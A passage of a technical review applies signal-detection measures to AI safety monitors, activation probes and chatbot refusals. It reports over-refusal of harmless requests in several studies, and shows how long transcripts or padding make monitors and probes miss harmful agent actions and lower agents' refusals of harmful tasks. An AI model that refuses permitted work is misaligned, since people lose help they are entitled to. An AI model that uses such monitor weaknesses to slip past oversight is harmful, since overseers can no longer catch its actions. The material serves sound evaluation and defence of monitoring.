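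Ranking the three models also requires false-alarm data. If two monitors had the same d′ of 3.70, one that flagged 2% of harmless transcripts would miss 5% of harmful actions, while one that flagged 0.2% would miss 21%. The second would miss about four times as many only because its instruction made it more cautious about flagging.

Operators can adopt reminders and repeated checks without knowing why they work, as long as the monitor catches more harmful actions with them and stays within its false-alarm limit on long harmless sessions. A few hundred transcripts of such sessions are enough to check a 2% limit.

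### Graded suspicion on matched transcripts

*Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, measured how monitors score harmless transcripts at each length. Seven Claude models from the 3.5, 4 and 4.5 generations rated transcripts for suspicion on a scale from 1 to 5. In each transcript, an agent read a user's emails to find out what she owed her friends and then paid them. The harmful transcripts contained a violation, such as a payment to the wrong person or from the wrong budget, and each had a harmless twin that differed only in the violation. The transcripts ranged from under 10,000 to over 50,000 tokens, with 20 for each combination of length band and position.

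The main measure was the "suspicion gap", the average score of harmful transcripts minus that of harmless ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap shrank as transcripts got longer and was close to zero above 50,000 tokens. Beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors rated harmless transcripts as more suspicious than harmful ones.

A shifted threshold cannot explain this, because d′ is zero when the two averages coincide. So this is better evidence of lost discrimination than a count of misses. But a five-point scale is coarse. If a monitor's scores rise until nearly every transcript gets a 4 or a 5, harmful transcripts have no room to score higher than the rest, although a finer scale might still have separated them.

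Yang and colleagues prefer the gap to AUC because they consider AUC less sensitive to what they call paranoia, the tendency to suspect harmless activity. But paranoia can also leave the gap unchanged. If the average harmless score rose from 1.5 to 3.5 and the average harmful score from 3 to 5, the gap would stay at 1.5, while false alarms would rise sharply at any cut-off near 3. Yang and colleagues also show the two averages separately, which makes such a shift visible.

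In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger's monitors became more likely to miss harmful actions, while Yang and colleagues' monitors became more likely to flag harmless ones. The monitors' instructions may partly explain this difference. Martin and Roger worded theirs to keep false alarms low, whereas Yang and colleagues told the monitor to look for anything the user might find concerning. The studies also used different models, tasks and lengths, so false-alarm data from one cannot fill gaps in the other.

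Some monitors gave no rating for some transcripts. On one kind of prohibited payment, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused all the transcripts shorter than 40,000 tokens and more than three quarters of the longer ones. Length did not cause these refusals, since they were more frequent on short transcripts. Yang and colleagues believe the model mistook the question for a request to help with money laundering. An evaluator should count such refusals separately, like the guard models' unparseable outputs.

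To restore the gap, Yang and colleagues first had a model read the whole transcript and write a neutral list of relevant facts, which they call a ledger. A second model then rated only the ledger. For most kinds of violation, this raised Sonnet 4.5's gap above 1.5 on transcripts of more than 50,000 tokens. The weakest model, Claude Haiku 3.5, gained little on the harder violations.

The comparison includes harmless twins, so a lower threshold does not explain the wider gap. But the instruction for writing the ledger was tailored to each kind of violation, while the ordinary monitor had only a general instruction, so part of the improvement may come from knowing what to look for. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) reports that, even in short exchanges, telling nine models what to check raised their average balanced accuracy from 58.9% to 83.8%. Giving the ordinary monitor equally specific instructions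 along with the full transcript would separate the effect of the instructions from that of the ledger.

### Monitors that do not decline

Xu also tested whether monitors get worse as conversations grow, by asking them to decide whether an assistant had revealed another customer's data. A single transcript contained no clue, because the revealed value looked like a legitimate one. As expected, monitors that saw only one transcript scored between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length. Xu therefore gave them a second run of the same request, with the other customer's data changed, and a rule to block the answer if it differed between the two runs.

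With both runs and the rule, average balanced accuracy fell smoothly as transcripts grew from 2 to 64 turns, but none of the seven models followed that pattern. Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen2.5-72B lost up to 39 points and ended barely above chance, while the other five stayed level or gained up to 9 points. Results on short transcripts did not predict which models would decline. These models were older than those in *Classifier Context Rot*, and the transcripts were much shorter, but operators still have good reason to test their own monitor rather than rely on an average.

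Either lost discrimination or a shifted threshold could have caused the 39-point drop, since both can lower balanced accuracy, just as they can plain accuracy. A shifted threshold alone would lower the balanced accuracy of the monitor in the table above from 96.5% to about 70%, and further if the threshold kept rising. For the two models that declined, separate hit and false-alarm rates would show whether they had begun to approve nearly everything or to block harmful and harmless answers about equally often.

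## Activation probes as inputs grow

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes for every token. Since the model computes them anyway, running a probe takes far less compute than having a second language model read the same text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and reports that its findings informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini.

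The simplest probe scores each token with a learned weighted sum of its activations. An operator needs one score per input, so the probe has to combine, or pool, anything from a few dozen to a million token scores. Because the pooled score depends on the number of tokens, pooling can reduce discrimination or shift scores relative to a fixed threshold, even if the language model represents a harmful passage equally well in short and long inputs.

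### Averaging the token scores

Suppose the scores of harmless tokens vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A harmful input of L tokens contains k harmful ones, whose scores are δ higher on average.

The average of L harmless scores has a standard deviation of 1/√L, because independent variations partly cancel out. The k harmful tokens raise the average by kδ/L. Dividing the second quantity by the first gives

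d′ = (kδ/L) ÷ (1/√L) = kδ/√L

If an input contains 10 harmful tokens, each raised by 3 standard deviations, d′ is 3.0 when the input is 100 tokens long and 0.3 when it is 10,000 tokens long. The longer input reduces the signal 100-fold but the noise only 10-fold.

A threshold at an average score of 0.16 gives 5% false alarms on short inputs and catches 91% of the harmful ones. Long harmful inputs average only 0.003, with a standard deviation of 0.01, so the probe flags no long inputs at that threshold. Lowering the threshold until the probe flags 5% of long harmless inputs raises the hit rate to only 9%, so nearly all of the loss is lost discrimination. The hit and false-alarm rates at the original threshold would, on their own, suggest an extremely strict criterion instead.

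This calculation assumes that the number of harmful tokens, k, stays the same as the input grows. If harmful tokens instead make up a constant share of the input, k grows in proportion to L and d′ rises with √L, so averaging works better on long inputs.

### Taking the highest token score

A probe can instead use the highest score of any token, which is the any-chunk rule with one-token chunks. Harmless filler cannot lower the highest score, but a false alarm becomes more likely as the input gets longer, as it does with more chunks.

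The chance that a harmless token scores above a high level t is roughly e^(−t²/2), leaving out a factor that changes more slowly. Among L tokens, about L × e^(−t²/2) score above t. This number equals 1 when

t = √(2 ln L)

so the highest harmless score should be near that level. The formula gives 3.0 for 100 tokens and 4.3 for 10,000. The true medians are lower, at about 2.5 and 3.8, but they grow by a similar amount.

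A threshold of 3.28 gives a false alarm on 5% of harmless 100-token inputs. An input of 10,000 tokens has 100 times as many chances to exceed it, so the probability of no false alarm falls from 0.95 to 0.95^100, or less than 1%. The threshold only has to rise to 4.41 to restore the 5% rate, and many harmful tokens still score above that.

| Pooling | Tokens | Hits at the original threshold | False alarms at the original threshold | Hits with the threshold reset to 5% false alarms |
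|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 100 | 91% | 5% | 91% |
| Average | 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 9% |
| Maximum | 100 | 99% | 5% | 99% |
| Maximum | 10,000 | almost 100% | 99% | 58% |

The same token scores make one probe look far too strict and the other far too lenient. Both probes have also lost discrimination, but the one that uses the maximum score has lost much less.

### Tokens that are not independent

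Real token scores are correlated, partly because each token's activation already contains information from the tokens before it, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes. If tokens came in blocks of m with identical scores, an input would have only L/m independent scores. With averaging, d′ would be lower by a factor of √m at every length, but would still fall as 1/√L. With the maximum, a long input would still have 100 times as many blocks as a short one, so a 5% false-alarm rate would still rise to 99%.

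A correlation across the whole input has a larger effect on averaging. For example, a harmless manual on network security may raise the score of every token slightly, and averaging more tokens does not remove this shared shift. If every pair of tokens in an input has correlation ρ, the formula becomes

d′ = kδ/√(L[1 + (L − 1)ρ])

With ρ at 0.01, d′ in the example falls from 2.1 to 0.03. On long inputs, d′ is inversely proportional to L instead of √L. For the maximum, a shared shift makes false alarms cluster in certain documents, as they do with chunks, so a calculation that assumes independence overstates the false-alarm rate.

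Context can also help the probe. If a harmful request changes the activations of the text after it, many later tokens also score higher, and k is larger than the number of tokens in the request.

### The Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes only on short prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. To test the probes on long prompts, they added code from public repositories to coding requests and harmful requests. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful ones, the request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

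For each probe, Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold with the lowest weighted error on validation prompts, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a miss. All of these prompts were short, so the thresholds were set without regard to length. But they report misses and false alarms separately for short and long prompts, which makes a diagnosis possible.

Each cell below gives the value for short prompts and then for long ones. The d′ values are calculated here from the published rates, under the same assumptions as for the guard models. Where a rate was 0% or 100%, the table gives a lower limit for d′ based on the 95% confidence limit for that rate.

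| Pooling | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 86% → 1% | 1.1% → 0.5% | 3.4 → 0.2 |
| Attention | 90% → 12% | 0.3% → 0% | 4.0 → at least 1.5 |
| Maximum of a moving average | 89% → 98% | 1.0% → 13.6% | 3.5 → 3.2 |
| Maximum, in a probe trained with attention | 92% → 100% | 1.9% → 44% | 3.5 → at least 2.4 |
| Maximum of rolling attention averages | 91% → 97% | 0.7% → 1.2% | 3.8 → 4.1 |
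| Attention, with long prompts in training | 91% → 99% | 0.6% → 1.2% | 3.8 → 4.5 |

The averaging probe lost almost all its discrimination, as the formula predicts. If its threshold were reset to restore the short-prompt false-alarm rate, it would catch only about 2% of the long attacks.

An attention probe computes a weighted average over tokens, using learned weights that add up to 1. Hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens can therefore together outweigh a few harmful ones, even if each gets very little weight. The attention probe tested by Kramár and colleagues missed 88% of the long attacks and raised no false alarms on 812 harmless long prompts. It may have lost much of its discrimination, or its threshold may have become far too high. If d′ had stayed at 4.0, the false-alarm rate would be about one in 10 million, too low to measure with 812 prompts. Kramár and colleagues write that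 attention probes flag too much in long contexts, but their results show this probe flagging too little.

Another probe, MultiMax, was trained with attention pooling but run with a form of maximum pooling. It has several sets of learned weights, takes the highest token score for each set and adds these scores up. It caught every long attack but flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts.

A second set of published results helps to explain that 44%. A miss counted only a fifth as much as before, which led to stricter thresholds. The same design then flagged 3.8% of harmless long prompts and still caught 98% of long attacks. That gives a d′ of 3.8, no lower than on short prompts, so most of the false alarms came from a threshold that was too low for long inputs. On short prompts, the stricter threshold reduced hits from 92% to 76%, so an operator would want a different threshold for each length.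 Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data, so the two sets of results may come from different trained copies.

Their preferred design computes an attention-weighted average over every window of 10 neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) had earlier used the maximum of plain rolling averages. In the worked example, if the 10 harmful tokens are adjacent, their window average lies 3√10, or about 9.5, standard deviations above the mean for harmless windows. The highest harmless window in a 10,000-token input would be only about 4 standard deviations above that mean, so the scores of harmful and harmless inputs would hardly overlap. This advantage shrinks if the harmful tokens are scattered.

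Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but took 22 times as much compute. Kramár and colleagues therefore also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, to search for better designs. Its best design caught 95% of long attacks with 1.7% false alarms. But the search used some long prompts to score its candidates, so this is a weaker test of whether a design developed on short prompts works on long ones.

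The long and short prompts contained different harmful requests. Those in the long prompts may have been easier to recognise, which could explain why some probes appeared to discriminate better on long inputs. The number of long attacks is also unclear. The paper gives counts of 1,718 and 436, but nearly all its miss rates correspond to a whole number of misses out of 231.

### Smaller tests of length and disturbance

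Length does not always harm a detector that uses internal states. *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes a detector of false statements that uses a model's attention patterns and activations. It was trained on texts of up to about 1,200 tokens and tested on texts of up to about 2,700. AUC did not fall with length and was highest for the longest texts. But this range is narrow, and even the averaging formula predicts that d′ would fall by only about a third between 1,200 and 2,700 tokens.

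*Latent Undertow* (2026) tested typing errors rather than length, but it compared hit rates at a matched false-alarm rate, which most studies of length do not do. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, typos lowered the hit rate of a single-token probe by 12 points, and resetting the threshold could not recover the loss. Probes that pooled several tokens lost at most half a point when the typos were in one place, but about 3.8 points when they were spread through the text. Pooling therefore protects a probe against a local disturbance for the same reason that averaging hides a local attack.

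### When the probe succeeds and the answer fails

Probes can also help diagnose a guard model or monitor that gives its own verdict. If a probe separates harmful from harmless inputs but the verdicts do not, the model represents the relevant information without using it, so retraining it to recognise harm from scratch may be unnecessary.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, compare the AUC of a probe with the AUC of the model's own margin between its two possible answers. When the answers are uninformative, they distinguish three cases:

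- If the margin still has a high AUC, the threshold is wrong and resetting it should repair the answers.
- If the probe has a high AUC but the margin is near 0.5, the model represents the information without using it in its answer, and no threshold will help.
- If both are near 0.5, the probe has found no information to recover.

Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions about whether a conclusion followed from given premises, although the correct answer to half of them was "no". Its answers alone therefore showed no discrimination. The probe's AUC was 0.96 and the margin's was 0.89, so most of the information had reached the margin. A single new threshold, tested on logical structures not used to choose it, raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

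In another of their tasks, the model read a series of moves across a grid and judged a claim about the final position. On short paths, the probe had an AUC of 0.70 and the margin had an AUC of 0.59. On paths too long for the model to follow without writing out its reasoning, the AUCs fell to 0.58 and 0.54, only slightly better than chance. A low AUC doesn't prove that the information is absent, since a different kind of probe might find it.

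*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports that when models reasoned at length before answering, their accuracy on unaltered problems fell from 29.1% to 12.8%, but the AUC of a probe for errors changed by no more than 0.004. The models generated about five times as many tokens in this mode, but the two modes also differed in other ways, so length may not have caused the fall in accuracy.

The position a probe reads matters a great deal in long inputs. In the models discussed here, a token's activations depend on the tokens before it but not on those after it, so a harmful passage at the start of an input has the same activations however much filler follows. A probe that reads the passage's own tokens will succeed at any length, even if no information about the passage reaches the final position, where the model gives its verdict. Testing whether the information gets there requires a probe at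 that final position.

### Recognising AI-written text

*Represented but misread* compared probes with models' answers on whether a person or an AI wrote a text, a question that language models answer badly. It tested six base models, trained only to predict text, and the versions their developers trained further to act as assistants. The German test texts were 300 chat messages cut to 25 words, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries.

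The probes read the activations at the last token of the prompt, two thirds of the way through the model's layers. The study kept all texts derived from the same human original on the same side of the train/test split, so a probe could not succeed by recognising a topic. For the model's answers, the study computed d′ from the AUC of the log-probability difference between "AI" and "human", so d′ did not depend on the threshold.

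| Texts | Probes, median d′ | Answers of base models, median d′ | Answers of assistant models, median d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.35 | −0.22 | −0.71 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.66 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.70 | 0.22 | −0.03 |

The medians for the answers come from the six published values in each group, all for the same plain prompt.

In 23 of the 36 conditions with that prompt, a model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. The threshold problem that Villuri and colleagues found may partly explain this, but not fully, because the graded preferences of several models had a clearly negative d′. These models favoured "AI" more strongly for human texts than for AI texts, and moving the threshold cannot reverse the order of the texts. Qwen3-8B, for instance, had a d′ of −1.01 on the newspaper segments after assistant training.

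The models may instead have relied on misleading features. After assistant training, most of them treated long words and a formal style as signs of AI authorship in the chat messages, although the AI texts there were less formal. Training OLMo 2 on about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts raised its d′ to 2.18 on the newspaper segments and 1.39 on the textbook summaries, but its d′ on the chat messages was −0.58. A probe trained on the newspaper segments also tended to rank the chat messages in reverse, so the features that reveal AI authorship differ between kinds of text.

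The study found a clearer case with negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated true statements from false ones perfectly in the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, but the d′ of the models' answers was only 0.80 for OLMo 2 and −0.88 for Apertus. After the first stage of assistant training, d′ rose to 3.36 for OLMo 2 and 4.54 for Apertus, the highest value the test could measure. The information was already present before this training, which taught the models to use it.

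The study did not vary input length, so these results illustrate the method but do not show what happens as inputs grow. The models were also fairly small (4 to 12 billion parameters), and the newspaper segments came from only 14 articles. Most of the German texts cannot be shared, so other researchers can fully repeat only the tests on true and false statements.

### What a successful probe proves

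A successful probe shows that someone with labelled examples can decode the information from the activations, but not that the model uses it or could use it. The probe learns from the labels which combination of activations to use, but the model may have no mechanism connecting that combination to its answer.

In the authorship results, a simple classifier based on word frequencies reached a d′ of 1.73 on the chat messages, higher than the typical probe. Even a probe on the average input embedding, which represents the words before the model has processed them, reached 1.48. The deeper probes may therefore have picked up ordinary differences in vocabulary rather than any judgement by the model about who wrote the text. An evaluator who trains a probe on long harmful inputs should also train a classifier on the words alone for comparison.

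Changing the activations and observing the answer gives stronger evidence. *Represented but misread* did this with Apertus, whose d′ on the textbook summaries had fallen from 0.43 to −0.04 in the first stage of assistant training. It replaced the trained model's activations halfway through the layers with those of the base model. Replacing them only at the summary tokens did not help, but replacing them at the question and the other tokens after the summary raised d′ to 0.41. At that depth, the trained model's activations for the summary were still good enough, and the drop came from how the later tokens used them. In earlier layers, the activations for the summary also contributed to the drop.

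## Refusals under system prompts and long padding

A chatbot that declines a request has in effect classified it as harmful, so d′ and c can describe its refusals just as they describe a guard model's flags. Refusals of harmful requests are hits, and refusals of harmless ones, which researchers call over-refusal, are false alarms. The examples in *OR-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for over-refusal, include a question about Harry Potter's criminal history and a shopkeeper asking which shoplifting methods to look out for.

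A company that runs a chatbot usually has no numerical cut-off for refusals, but it can reword the system prompt, the instructions that the model reads before the user's messages. The new wording might help the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or it might only make the model more likely to refuse.

### Eight kinds of system prompt

Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models the same requests under 72 different system prompts. The prompts belonged to eight families, each with its own priority, such as answering directly (Answer), refusing unsafe requests (Refuse), asking about unclear intent (Clarify) or answering only when there is enough evidence (Evidence). Each family had three levels of clarity: a vague statement of the priority, explicit conditions for applying it, and those conditions plus a default for uncertain cases. The full set of requests contained 600 harmful requests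 from the HarmBench and XSTest benchmarks and 250 harmless requests from XSTest that sound harmful.

They computed d′ and c for every combination of model, family and clarity, 312 in all, and used partial η² (eta squared) to measure how strongly each factor affected the results:

partial η² = SS(effect) / [SS(effect) + SS(error)]

SS is a sum of squared deviations. For prompt family, SS(effect) measures how far the family averages lie from the overall average, and SS(error) is the variation that model, family and clarity together do not explain. A value of 0 means the factor makes no difference, and a value near 1 means its effect is much larger than the unexplained variation. Each value compares one factor only with the unexplained variation, so the values for several factors can add up to more than 1.

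| Factor | Partial η² for d′ | Partial η² for c |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Prompt family | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Prompt clarity | 0.014 | 0.188 |

Model choice had the largest effect on both discrimination (d′) and the criterion (c). Prompt family affected c much more than d′, and the effect of clarity on d′ was not statistically significant. Average c fell from 0.55 under Answer prompts to 0.30 under Refuse prompts, and from 0.51 to 0.36 as prompts went from vague to explicit with a default. If d′ stays at its average of about 2.37, replacing an Answer prompt with a Refuse prompt raises refusals of harmful requests from about 74% to 81%, and of harmless ones from about 4% to 7%.

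The gap in partial η², 0.286 for c and 0.080 for d′, makes the effect on d′ look smaller than it is. Because d′ is the difference between two z-values and c is half their sum, independent errors of equal size in the z-values produce twice as much noise in d′ as in c. Prompt families that moved d′ and c by equal amounts would therefore give a partial η² of about 0.09 for d′, close to the observed 0.080. The averages are consistent with this estimate. Average d′ was 2.46 under Answer prompts and 2.25 under Evidence prompts, a difference of 0.21, compared with the largest difference in c of 0.25. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, increasing d′ from 2.25 to 2.46 would raise the hit rate from about 73% to 79%, which would matter to an operator.

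Consistency across models is better evidence that system prompts mainly move the criterion. All 13 models refused more readily under Refuse prompts than under Answer prompts, while the direction of the differences in d′ between prompt families varied by model. An operator can therefore expect a Refuse prompt to produce more refusals, but has little reason to expect any particular prompt to improve discrimination.

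Tests that contain only harmless requests cannot separate a shifted threshold from lost discrimination, because they provide no hit rate. *AOR-Bench* (2026), which tests models that take spoken input, found that system prompts about safety generally raised refusals and prompts about helpfulness tended to lower them. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) found that prompts emphasising safety increased over-refusal on three sets of harmless requests. These results fit a shifted threshold, but worse discrimination could also explain the extra refusals.

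### Safe answers that are not refusals

A model can handle a harmful request safely without refusing it outright. It might decline to explain how to make a poison but offer advice on storing chemicals, or ask why the user wants to know. Gupta and Tanwisuth counted both kinds of reply as non-refusals when calculating d′ and c, so these replies to harmful requests counted as misses.

This choice can lower d′ without any change in what the model recognises. A model that flatly refuses 90% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones has a d′ of 2.93. If it starts offering safe help with a third of the harmful requests it used to refuse, its hit rate drops to 60%, and d′ falls to 1.90 if false alarms stay at 5%. This may partly explain the lower d′ under Clarify and Evidence prompts, because both families tell the model to ask questions when information is missing. Gupta and Tanwisuth accordingly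 describe their d′ as a measure of how refusals separate the two kinds of request, not how well a model recognises harm.

The labels are also uncertain. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, sorted replies into six categories without seeing the requests. One person checked 105 of the final labels and agreed with 72. Disagreement was greatest for safe help. The person put 27 replies in this category, but only five of them had the same automated label. Another 15 were labeled compliance, which doesn't affect d′ because both categories count as non-refusals, but six were labeled refusals, which does affect it. All 105 replies came from the three proprietary models in the study, so the check provides little evidence about the labels for the other ten models.

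Those three models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also answered only 28 to 30 of the requests because of the cost. All 13 models had 28 requests in common, and only eight of those were harmful. A model that consistently misses one of the eight loses roughly one unit of d′, so the published gap of 1.2 between Gemini (4.08) and Claude (2.88) could come from one or two requests. The main finding does not depend on these small samples, since prompt family also had a larger partial η² for c (0.360) than for d′ (0.063) among the ten models that answered all 850 requests.

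Other studies define refusal differently. The judge in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) also counts a reply as "not refused" if it declines the core request but offers alternatives. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) grades replies from 1, a direct answer, to 5, a refusal that also rejects safe neighbouring requests or ends the conversation. An evaluator can set the cutoff for refusal at different grades to get several points on the ROC curve from the same replies, as Broadbent and Gregory did with their watchers' confidence ratings. However, the upper grades partly measure tone, and a reply that lectures the user does not necessarily reflect stronger suspicion than one that politely declines.

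### Evidence on a scale with a fixed zero

Because c depends on a test's mix of items, Dong and colleagues built a common scale for comparing models. Their test, FLIPACT, has 1,880 questions, and a rule computes how strong the evidence for "yes" is in each one. The questions are about everyday actions rather than harm, but they pose the same kind of decision.

Each question describes something in an abnormal state and a tool, and asks whether using the tool is a wise choice. The evidence score is the distance from the normal state before the action minus the distance after it. A humidifier that adds two steps of moisture to a room two steps too dry brings it back to normal, so the score is +2 and the answer is yes. In a room that is two steps too wet, the same humidifier scores −2 and the answer is no. Dong and colleagues then fit a curve to each model's answers:

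P(yes) = σ[a(ΔU − τ)]

Here ΔU is the evidence score and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The slope a measures discrimination, and τ is the score at which the fitted curve crosses 50%. The rule puts the boundary between yes and no just above zero for every model, so a model with a positive τ outputs yes less often than the evidence warrants.

Among 44 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, discrimination generally rose with size within a family. In the Qwen3 family, the slope was 0.34 at 4 billion parameters and 0.58 at 32 billion. Size did not determine the criterion τ, which was +2.18 for one 24-billion-parameter release of Mistral-Small and −1.10 for another. With reasoning mode off, the test could determine the criterion well for 21 models, and 18 of them had a positive τ.

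Extended reasoning significantly improved discrimination only in models with 4 billion parameters or fewer. In three larger models, it made "yes" answers more likely without significantly improving discrimination. This is another reason to test a monitor with longer reasoning on harmless transcripts before concluding that the reasoning improves its discrimination.

The fitted curves should be read with some caution because models responded to whether the evidence was positive but hardly at all to how strong it was. The median model answered "yes" to only about half of the helpful actions, even those scored +3. In nine of the 21 models, the observed share of "yes" answers never reached 50%, so τ is an extrapolation, and Dong and colleagues use it only for its sign and to rank models. A psychometric curve that stays this far below 100% at its top does not look like a simple sideways shift.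 In a human observer, it would suggest lapses of attention, but a language model may also just favour the word "no".

### A preference for the word "No"

To test for a preference for answering "no", Dong and colleagues also asked the questions in reverse, for example whether using the tool would be a mistake. "No" then means the person should use it. A model that requires strong evidence before endorsing an action will rarely endorse it under either wording, but a model that favors "no" will appear to endorse it rarely under the usual wording and often under the reversed one.

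Let τ_d be the threshold on the evidence and b the preference for "no". If we convert the answers so that both curves show the share of endorsed actions, the usual wording gives a criterion of τ_d + b and the reversed wording gives τ_d − b. The threshold is the average of the two criteria, and the preference is half their difference.

| Model | Criterion, usual wording | Criterion, reversed wordings | Threshold on the evidence | Preference for "No" |
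|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-32B | +2.56 | −4.28 | −0.86 | +3.42 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +3.07 | −3.41 | −0.17 | +3.24 |
| Qwen3-14B | +2.62 | +1.46 | +2.04 | +0.58 |
| phi-4 | +1.45 | +2.93 | +2.19 | −0.74 |

The reversed values in the table are calculated from the published threshold and preference. For values beyond ±3, only the sign is meaningful, because they lie outside the range of evidence in the test. GLM-4-32B and Qwen3-14B look almost equally strict under the usual wording, but GLM's strictness comes entirely from its preference for "no", while Qwen3-14B requires more evidence. Of the 16 models given the reversed test, four appeared strict only because of this preference, and the other 12 remained strict without it.

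The same ambiguity affects any safety classifier that answers with a fixed word. Martin and Roger's monitors had to answer "true" or "false", and more misses on long transcripts could mean that length strengthened a preference for "false". To test this, one could ask the monitors at each length both whether the transcript contains a harmful action and whether it contains none.

The distinction between a word preference and a strict threshold matters little if the operator never changes the question, because a new cut-off corrects either one equally well. It matters when someone rewrites the question. If "no" came to mean "harmful", a cut-off that compensates for a preference for "no" would make the errors worse.

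### Why a criterion does not carry over to another benchmark

The midpoint from which c is measured depends on a benchmark's mix of harmful and harmless items. Suppose a model gives ordinary harmless requests an average score of 0, alarming but harmless ones such as the nurse's question an average of 1, and harmful requests an average of 3, all with a standard deviation of 1. If it refuses anything above 1.64, it refuses about 91% of harmful requests.

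On a benchmark with ordinary harmless requests, the model has a false-alarm rate of 5%, a d′ of 3.0 and a c of +0.14. On one whose harmless requests sound alarming, the figures are 26%, 2.0 and −0.36. The model's threshold is 1.64 on both, although c makes it seem slightly reluctant to refuse on the first and fairly quick to refuse on the second.

Dong and colleagues found that real criteria disagree in this way. Across 18 models, the FLIPACT criterion barely correlated with c on two of four other benchmarks about when to act, and correlated weakly (0.19) on a third. The correlation on the fourth was 0.51, but three models accounted for most of it. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, was strict on FLIPACT, with a τ of +2.88, but lenient on the tool-calling benchmark When2Call, with a c of −0.52. If a model really does treat the two subjects differently, that could add to the effect of the items.

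Changes in the criterion carried over from FLIPACT to outside benchmarks much better than its level did. Dong and colleagues trained models to imitate copies of themselves that had been steered by adding a fixed direction to their activations. On FLIPACT, this training shifted the criterion, c, towards acting, and c moved the same way in all 23 combinations of model and outside benchmark that they scored. Comparing c for one model before and after a change, on the same items, is therefore informative even where the model's absolute c is not.

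On their own, the steering results are weak evidence that the criterion can move without a change in d′, because the steering strength was chosen only from settings that kept d′ within 25% of its original value. The imitation results are stronger evidence. None of the four trained models showed a significant change in slope, although the test was too imprecise to rule out a meaningful change in two of them. On five outside benchmarks, AUC changed by less than 0.02.

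A criterion shift helps only if it goes in the right direction. Among the models trained this way, balanced accuracy rose by up to six points in every case where the model started out strict, and fell or stayed about level where it started out lenient. When Dong and colleagues steered five models towards acting on five benchmarks, balanced accuracy fell in 12 of the 25 cases. When they used 50 labelled examples from each benchmark to choose the direction and strength, it fell in only one. An operator who wants to correct a model's refusals should likewise measure them on requests from the intended use, rather than rely on a criterion published for another test.

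### Agents with padded inputs

*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents still refuse harmful tasks when their input contains a lot of other text. It used AgentHarm, a benchmark of multi-step tasks with simulated tools, and focused on the easiest version, in which each of the 44 tasks comes with detailed instructions. The padding came before or after the task and was up to 200,000 tokens long, or 800,000 in one case. It consisted of random tokens, fiction, articles on related topics or descriptions of other tasks.

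With random tokens after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% without padding to about 40% at 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80%. Its rate at 200,000 tokens is given as about 10% in the abstract but as half the original rate in the results section, which would be about 40%. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate dipped slightly and then jumped near its maximum input length, and GPT-5's stayed very high.

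Padding appears to have made GPT-4.1-nano stricter and Grok 4 Fast more lenient. Testing this requires refusal rates on harmless tasks. Hadeliya and colleagues scored harmless tasks and note that Grok 4 Fast sometimes refuses these too, but they published these refusal rates only as a chart, without the figures needed to compute d′ and c.

The next table shows how much depends on those rates. It uses the abstract's figures for harmful tasks and hypothetical rates for harmless ones, assuming that without padding GPT-4.1-nano refuses 1% of harmless tasks and Grok 4 Fast refuses 10%. Each cell gives the value without padding, then with 200,000 tokens of padding.

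| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused (assumed) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 5% → 40% | 1% → 18% | 0.68 → 0.68 | 1.99 → 0.59 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 5% → 40% | 1% → 1% | 0.68 → 2.07 | 1.99 → 1.29 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 5% → 40% | 1% → 40% | 0.68 → 0 | 1.99 → 0.25 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 80% → 10% | 10% → 0.03% | 2.12 → 2.12 | 0.22 → 2.34 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 80% → 10% | 10% → 1% | 2.12 → 1.04 | 0.22 → 1.80 |
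| Grok 4 Fast | 80% → 10% | 10% → 10% | 2.12 → 0 | 0.22 → 1.28 |

If harmless refusals move from 1% to 18% in GPT-4.1-nano and from 10% to 0.03% in Grok 4 Fast, only the criterion has shifted. If both models end up refusing harmful and harmless tasks equally often, they have lost all discrimination. GPT-4.1-nano could also have become better at telling harmful tasks from harmless ones. With 44 harmless tasks, an evaluator could easily distinguish a refusal rate of 1% from one of 40%, but not 0.03% from 1%.

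Therefore, even if refusals rise in one model and fall in another, this does not establish that the criterion shifted in opposite directions, because a single cause could produce both changes. Suppose that padding prevents each model from processing the task, so that it refuses at some fixed rate whatever the task is. Refusals of harmful tasks will then probably rise in a model that used to refuse 5% of them and fall in one that used to refuse 80%. If the figure in the results section is right, both models ended near 40%.

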